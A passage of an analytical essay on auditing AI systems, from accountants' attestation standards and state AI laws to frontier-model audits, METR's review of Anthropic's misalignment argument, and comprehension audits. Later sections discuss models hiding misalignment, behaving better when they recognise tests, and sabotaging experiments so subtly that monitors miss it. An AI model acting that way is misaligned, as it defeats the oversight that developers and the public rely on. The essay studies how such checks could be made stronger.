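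Weaver, another accounting firm, makes a plainer mistake in *AUP Engagements Offer More Flexibility*, which calls agreed-upon procedures "a type of limited assurance project". A review gives limited assurance. For agreed-upon procedures, PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, an older version of the standard, rules out both an opinion and "negative assurance", the term for a conclusion that nothing came to the accountant's attention. If accounting firms confuse agreed-upon procedures with a review, many buyers will too.

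Under that older standard, only the parties who had agreed to the procedures could use the report. The AICPA loosened its own rules in December 2019, and EY's *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019) says companies would have more opportunities to give such reports to stakeholders. This suits a vendor with 400 customers, but a customer that receives a finished report had no say in the tests and must judge for itself whether they were enough.

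### Compliance attestation under AT-C 315

An accountant can also report on whether a company complied with a particular set of requirements. The standard for these reports covers requirements in laws, regulations, rules, contracts and grants, according to *AT-C 315 Compliance Attestation*, a chapter of a practitioner's guide. For example, some electronic funds transfer networks require their members to complete a compliance examination.

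The NIST framework is none of these things. A vendor that ignores MEASURE 2.11 has broken no requirement, so an accountant has no compliance to test. A contract can change that. Suppose the bank's contract obliges the vendor to run each new version on 1,000 sample clauses and forbids it to release a version that misses more than 20. The accountant could then write:

> In our opinion, the vendor complied, in all material respects, with clause 14 of its contract with the bank from 1 January to 31 December 2026.

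The bank may infer that the vendor kept this promise. Another customer, with a different clause 14, learns almost nothing about its own contract.

A less specific clause might say only that the vendor "shall comply with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". That would make the framework binding, but the accountant would still need suitable criteria, and MEASURE 2.11 would still have no threshold.

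A better arrangement, modeled on the payment networks, would be for a group of banks to adopt one set of precise AI rules for their vendors and require a yearly examination against it. One report would then serve all the banks in the group.

### What buyers could do with the report

Large customers often send vendors long security questionnaires, and many now add questions about AI. A NIST-based report could cover the questions that every customer asks, such as whether the vendor keeps an inventory of its models and tests each release, which would probably shorten the questionnaires. A bank would still need to find out how well the vendor's tool reads the bank's own loan agreements and whether the vendor may train on the bank's documents.

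Sensiba claims that its procedures reports shorten sales cycles by giving procurement teams "audit-ready" evidence. It sells the reports and gives no figures, so its claim is weak evidence that buyers accept the reports instead of asking their own questions.

Assurance on new subjects can become common. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which is affiliated with the AICPA, said its member firms were getting more requests for attestation on subjects beyond financial statements. The Center later found that 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023 had third-party assurance on at least part of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy. That part could be as small as a single emissions figure in a 100-page report. A buyer of AI would likewise have to check which claims the accountant had covered.

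Comparing two vendors would be harder. Two clean opinions are comparable only if the criteria, limits and periods match. Lists of findings look easier to compare because they contain numbers, but suppose these are the results:

| | Clauses tested | Missed | Miss rate | Plausible range for the true rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 200 | 6 | 3% | About 1% to 6% |
| Vendor B | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | About 4% to 6% |

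Vendor A looks better, but with only 200 clauses, its tool could plausibly be as bad as vendor B's. If vendor A also picked easy contracts, the comparison is even less reliable.

Buyers could fix this themselves. A few banks could write one set of procedures, keep a common set of test contracts secret from vendors, and ask each vendor's accountant to run the procedures. The results would probably help the banks choose a product more than two clean opinions based on the NIST framework would.

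### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025). Much of the act concerns deliberate misuse. For example, a company may not develop AI with the intent to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully.

The state attorney general enforces these rules and must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. The penalty for a violation the company can't cure is between $80,000 and $200,000.

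The act also protects a company that discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, but it counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. The main NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 would probably both qualify.

A company can use the internal-review route only if it substantially complies with the framework, and it must still have discovered the violation. DLA Piper (2025) summarised this as if substantial compliance were a defence in itself, which the text doesn't support.

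The defence is also a limited reason to follow NIST, because a company can instead rely on feedback from other people or its own testing, including simulated attacks, and neither requires a framework. For example, if a vendor's testers find that one product team tuned a chatbot to encourage self-harm, the vendor could rely on that discovery even if it had never read the Profile.

Few vendors of ordinary business software should need the defence. Under the act, a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to show an intent to discriminate, so a hiring tool wouldn't break the rule just because its impact ratio was 77%. The cost of an examination would be hard to justify for Texas alone.

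### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take reasonable care. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could demonstrate this by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) contained a separate defence with two parts, both of which the company had to demonstrate. It had to have discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a suitable alternative framework.

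This was stricter than the Texas wording. An ISO certificate would have covered only half of the first option, and the company would have had to show compliance, not just substantial compliance, with a NIST text that has no pass mark. A market for NIST attestations might well have developed in response.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI act on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 act as "never implemented" and gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the new one. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new act.

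The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, doesn't mention NIST and has no defence for following a framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the act also drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for yearly impact assessments and a risk management programme. A vendor that still advertises its NIST programme as protection under Colorado's AI act is relying on the law that this act replaced.

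The state was still writing the detailed rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to the short compliance period. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement doesn't bind later enforcement.

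The new act would be easier to audit than the NIST framework. If a lender uses a covered system and turns someone down, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. For at least three years, it must also keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance. An accountant working under AT-C 315 could pick 25 rejected applicants and check whether the lender met the 30-day deadline for each.

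### Whether an attestation would prove the defence

The PCAOB's *AT Section 601*, an older version of the compliance standard, states that an accountant's report "does not provide a legal determination" of compliance but may help lawyers and others make one. An attestation would therefore be evidence for the Texas defence, and the court would decide how much weight to give it.

Suppose the Texas attorney general sues a vendor over something that happened in May 2027, and the vendor has a clean opinion on its NIST-based controls for 2026. The opinion is decent evidence that the controls worked through December 2026. The vendor would still have to show that they worked in May, and that its own internal review discovered the violation. If NIST had published a new version of the Profile in March 2027, the accountant would also have tested the controls against a version that was out of date by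 May.

The legal standard also differs from the accountant's. An accountant judges whether errors are material, but a court would have to decide what it means to comply "substantially" with a voluntary document, because the act's definitions don't cover the phrase. The court could reasonably require more or less than the accountant did.

A report can also help a regulator build a case against the vendor. After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand a company's performance metrics, the known limitations of its system and other relevant documents. A restricted-use label probably wouldn't exempt an accountant's report from that demand. If the report lists nine releases that went out untested, the state's lawyers would have a dated list to use as evidence. The vendor should still want to know about those releases, but its lawyers may prefer to learn of them through something other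 than an accountant's report.

### Auditors' liability and insurers

CAMICO, which insures accounting firms, described the risk from agreed-upon procedures as historically tiny. The report's readers had agreed that the procedures were sufficient, the accountant gave no opinion, and nobody else was supposed to see it. CAMICO expected the risk to grow. A bank that never agreed to the procedures can more easily complain that they were the wrong ones.

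An opinion is riskier for the accountant. If a bank buys the contract software because of a clean opinion and then loses $2 million over a clause the software missed, it may argue that a competent accountant would have noticed the poor testing. US states differ on when someone other than the client can sue an accountant. A restricted-use paragraph limits who can claim to have relied on the report. It also makes it harder for job applicants wrongly rejected by a hiring tool to bring a claim, since the accountant never meant the report for them.

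Fear of such claims should make accountants more careful. It could also lead them to favour the safest subjects, such as whether an AI policy exists, over the model tests that buyers need most.

Insurers might be the best customers for those tests. Sensiba suggests that its reports can demonstrate "Governance by Design" to insurers, but it doesn't name an insurer that lowered a premium because of one. Insurers need to estimate losses, and a clean opinion on controls gives them no figure on which to base an estimate.

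An insurer can use a reported finding to estimate losses. Suppose an accountant reports that an invoice-paying agent paid the wrong account in 3 of 500 simulated attacks. If the policyholder expects 200 similar attacks a year, each targeting an $8,000 payment, the insurer can estimate 1.2 wrong payments and a loss of $9,600 a year. Real attackers may be cleverer than the simulated ones, so the insurer would want to add a margin. It could also choose the simulated attacks itself and make the test procedures a condition of cover, which would stop the vendor from picking easy attacks.

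### When readers take a clean opinion as proof of safety

A busy purchasing manager may see the words "clean opinion" and "NIST" and stop reading. Sensiba's marketing encourages this by presenting its procedures reports as the answer to "How do we know your AI model can be trusted?" That question is much broader than whether someone recalculated an accuracy figure correctly.

The accountant can reduce the danger by putting the limits next to the opinion, where a reader will see them:

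> We did not assess whether a miss rate of 20% is acceptable, or whether the tool is safe for any particular use.

That won't help someone who sees only a badge on the vendor's website. The accountant could therefore use the engagement terms to bar the vendor from advertising itself as "NIST certified" or its product as "proven safe". The AICPA could help by giving the report a plain, accurate name, such as "report on AI risk controls".

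## Auditing the developers of the most advanced models

A SOC 2-style examination could cover part of what outsiders need to know about the companies whose models could do the most harm. An accountant can check who has access to a model and whether staff followed the release procedure. Judging whether the model might deceive its developer, or help someone build a weapon, requires specialists with deeper access than a SOC 2 auditor normally gets. METR did this kind of work in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It thought the conclusion was probably right but the case for it inadequate.

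### What a frontier audit would cover

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a type of audit for "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. They focus on companies that keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. The proposal doesn't cover a vendor that builds contract software on another firm's model, but they argue that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A carve-out report doesn't include an audit of that model.

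The auditor would verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The proposal covers four kinds of risk:

- Misuse: someone uses the model for a cyberattack, a weapon or fraud.
- Unintended behaviour: the model does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as deleting critical files.
- Information security: someone steals or tampers with the weights or customers' data.
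- Social harms: for example, users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm.

A SOC 2 opinion covers the system that management describes, whereas this audit covers the whole company. Suppose a developer has a public chatbot with strong safeguards and an internal research agent that has weaker ones and can access the training code. An auditor could be right about the chatbot and still give readers a false impression of the company. The proposal calls this an "abstraction error". The same error can occur if the developer changes a filter after the audit, or if two components are safe separately but not together.

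It can also occur if a developer protects its public product well but its weights badly. A thief who gets the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic define the scope of their existing SOC 2 reports by product, so a clean opinion on a commercial product does not necessarily cover the research servers where the next model is being trained.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

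The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The level depends partly on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access includes everything, including the weights.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
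|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; sample training logs; incident records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
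| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; full records of computing use | Tampered monitoring tools; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in encryption | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that its models can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-1, an auditor might test one system for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can. At AAL-2, the auditor would also switch off the safeguards, repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that the tested model is the one customers use. The developer could still have a stronger model that it hasn't mentioned. An AAL-3 auditor would look for one by comparing declared training runs with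 records of computing use. At AAL-4, the auditor would check the hardware before trusting those records.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, given investment. They expected AAL-3 and AAL-4 no earlier than 2027. The cost estimates are very uncertain. Some contributors work for organisations, including METR and AIUC, that would benefit from more demand for audits.

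### What the proposal takes from financial auditing

Limited and reasonable assurance are accountants' terms. The proposal equates reasonable assurance, which SOC 2 provides, with AAL-2, the second of its four levels. Financial auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, so the proposal adds AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are meant to catch a developer that is trying to deceive its auditor. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control treaty inspections.

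Much of the rest would be familiar to a SOC 2 auditor. The proposal treats a system card (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) as the equivalent of a financial statement, and safety measures as the equivalent of internal controls. A lead auditor takes responsibility for the specialists' work. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, much as an accountant would qualify or disclaim an opinion.

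The biggest difference from SOC 2 is that the auditor can choose the metrics and decide what counts as success, while a SOC 2 auditor tests controls that the company designed. The findings would also expire when the developer made an important change to the model or its safeguards, whereas a SOC 2 Type 2 opinion covers a period that has already ended.

At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, an energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron collapsed. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. Changing how auditors are paid may be harder here than it was for the factories in Gujarat, because there are so few frontier developers that an auditor can't easily avoid depending on one of them.

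### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic uses eight claims to argue that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For example, it claims that its models probably don't have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

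Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part, but it did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes that did not alter its conclusions.

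Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. That makes the low rating much less reassuring, because limited capability offers less protection with each stronger model.

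To argue that hidden misalignment is unlikely, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, its knowledge of how it trained these models, and alignment tests. This evidence falls short because earlier models were less capable, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

Anthropic also left some examples out of the public version. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

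The review seems to fall short even of AAL-1, since METR worked from a document and didn't test the models. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other material, and Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning on other risks too. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models that automate research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

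### Which findings a test of controls could have produced

An accountant who tested Anthropic's controls could have produced some of METR's findings, but not the most important ones.

| METR's finding | Could a control test have produced it? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring was weaker than it appeared in public | Partly, by checking what the monitors covered and how staff handled alerts |
| The models may have crossed an early-warning threshold | Only if the threshold was precise enough to measure |
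| Risk was low mainly because capabilities were limited | No, this takes tests of the models and expert judgement |
| The evidence couldn't confidently rule out misalignment | No, this takes a judgement about the whole argument |

Suppose a developer requires software to check every session in which a model uses internal tools, and staff to review each serious alert within a day. An accountant could compare the session logs with the software's logs and find that it had not checked 3% of sessions. The accountant could also sample 25 alerts and find that staff had not reviewed four of them. This is ordinary SOC 2 work, and the results would be useful. But if a model sabotaged an experiment so subtly that the software classed it as normal work, the accountant would find nothing wrong in the records.

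The developer sets the threshold, which raises the same problem as the risk tolerance in MEASURE 2.6. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons before the August report. That may have been a sensible response to new evidence, but a developer could also move a threshold to avoid crossing it. An accountant could at least report the old and new wording, the date and who approved the change. According to its amended securities filing, Anthropic concluded on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A control test could confirm that managers had made that forecast, but not that it was sound.

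An accountant could also help with the missing examples. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer publish a summary of its audit with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. An auditor who had seen the internal report could then object if the public version made the monitoring look better than it was.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR's access has since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It had already signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

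Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. By contrast, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR noted.

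METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. A SOC 2-style report on a frontier developer should follow the same rule. Readers would still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, which seems a reasonable compromise.

Whether METR is independent enough is disputed. A month before the new arrangement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people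 under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding its equity or depending on it financially, but they don't rule out friendships with people at the company. METR's published criticism shows that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but an evaluator that can lose its access still has a reason to stay on good terms.

### Licensed private verifiers and compulsory testing

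Requiring the audits by law would make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, governments would license private organisations and require AI developers to have one of them verify compliance. In such schemes, a government might set the highest acceptable risk of a model helping to make a biological weapon, and private specialists would work out how to test for that risk.

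This approach is attractive because private firms can pay specialists more than most governments can and change their methods faster. As with SOC 2, developers might favour lenient verifiers, so the government must be willing to withdraw a verifier's licence. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, that would inspect auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have final approval of the body's standards.

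Some developers now want compulsory testing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest firms would shape the rules to protect themselves from competition.

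Audit fees alone are a fairly weak basis for that objection. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but 5% of the budget for a start-up with $20 million to spend. A law could exempt small developers or, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, reserve the higher levels for those closest to the frontier, who already spend far more than $1 million on computing.

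The objection is stronger when it concerns who writes the tests and how long testing takes. If all the licensed verifiers had learned their methods inside two or three large companies, a new developer with a different design might wait months for approval. Amodei's support for compulsory testing is a good reason to keep developers from choosing the verifiers or setting the standards, though it doesn't make such testing a bad idea.

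### What California and New York require

Neither state's frontier AI law requires a developer to hire an outside auditor. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers their use of third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they could apparently comply by disclosing that none were.

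New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely and doesn't require an audit either. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly independent audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

An audit requirement alone would have achieved little. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and generally require only that a developer have some kind of safety policy. An auditor would then mostly be checking whether the developer follows its own policy, as in SOC 2. Brundage and colleagues also rate the two state laws as fully covering information security, partly covering misuse and unintended behaviour, and not covering social harms such as emotional dependence.

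### Whether staff understand AI-written research

In a newer proposal, Bodkin and colleagues call for "comprehension audits", in which the researchers who build the models have to explain their work to an independent auditor. According to them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Their reason for the audits is that an engineer can approve such code without understanding it, and the approval record will look the same whether or not the engineer understood it.

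Suppose a team has used several hundred AI agents to clean the data for a new model. The audit would go roughly as follows:

1. The auditor picks the project because it matters to the model, and studies it.
2. The people responsible explain it in a meeting, without help from AI. The auditor might ask why the agents deleted certain documents, and how the team knows that no test questions remain in the data.
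3. The auditor grades the team's understanding. One person needn't know everything, but someone on the team must understand each key aspect.
4. If the grade is too low, the team stops work on the project and on any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. The team can appeal.
5. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release models and has to withdraw the affected releases.

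The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the code's behavior and the process, but good familiarity with the results is enough. Nobody has to explain the model's behavior beyond what the field knows, which is sensible because researchers often can't explain it either.

This would fill a gap in SOC 2, because an accountant who tests change approvals can confirm only that someone approved the changes. Bodkin and colleagues say ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't test staff understanding either. They also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found more code but fewer human review comments per line. That suggests reviewers are giving each line less attention, though a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting.

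The grades would depend heavily on the auditor, so two auditors might grade the same team differently. A team could also understand its work perfectly and still build something dangerous. Because the auditor picks important projects, good grades wouldn't show how well staff understand the rest. Even so, the penalty gives researchers a strong reason to read what their agents produce, and a laboratory could try the method on a few projects without waiting for a law.

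### Ordinary attestation as a base layer

Ordinary audits already cover some of this work. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that cover the development of models as well as products. An accountant's examination could go further by testing records over a full year and listing the failures. It would be most useful for controls with clear rules and dated evidence, such as restricting who can copy model weights, keeping a complete list of models, and finishing the required tests before releasing a model.

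A specialist such as METR needs to know which models a company has before it can assess the most dangerous one. An accountant could check the company's list against its training logs and computing bills, the same method that would catch a hiring vendor's unregistered tenth version. METR's small staff could then spend their time on the models instead of the paperwork. The accountant would also have to follow rules on independence and record-keeping that don't apply to METR as a non-profit research group.

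For this to work, the examination would have to cover research systems and internal agents as well as products. The accountant and the evaluators would also need to share their findings with each other. If the accountant found that one training run in ten was missing from the list, METR would know that its tests of the listed models couldn't support a conclusion about the whole company.
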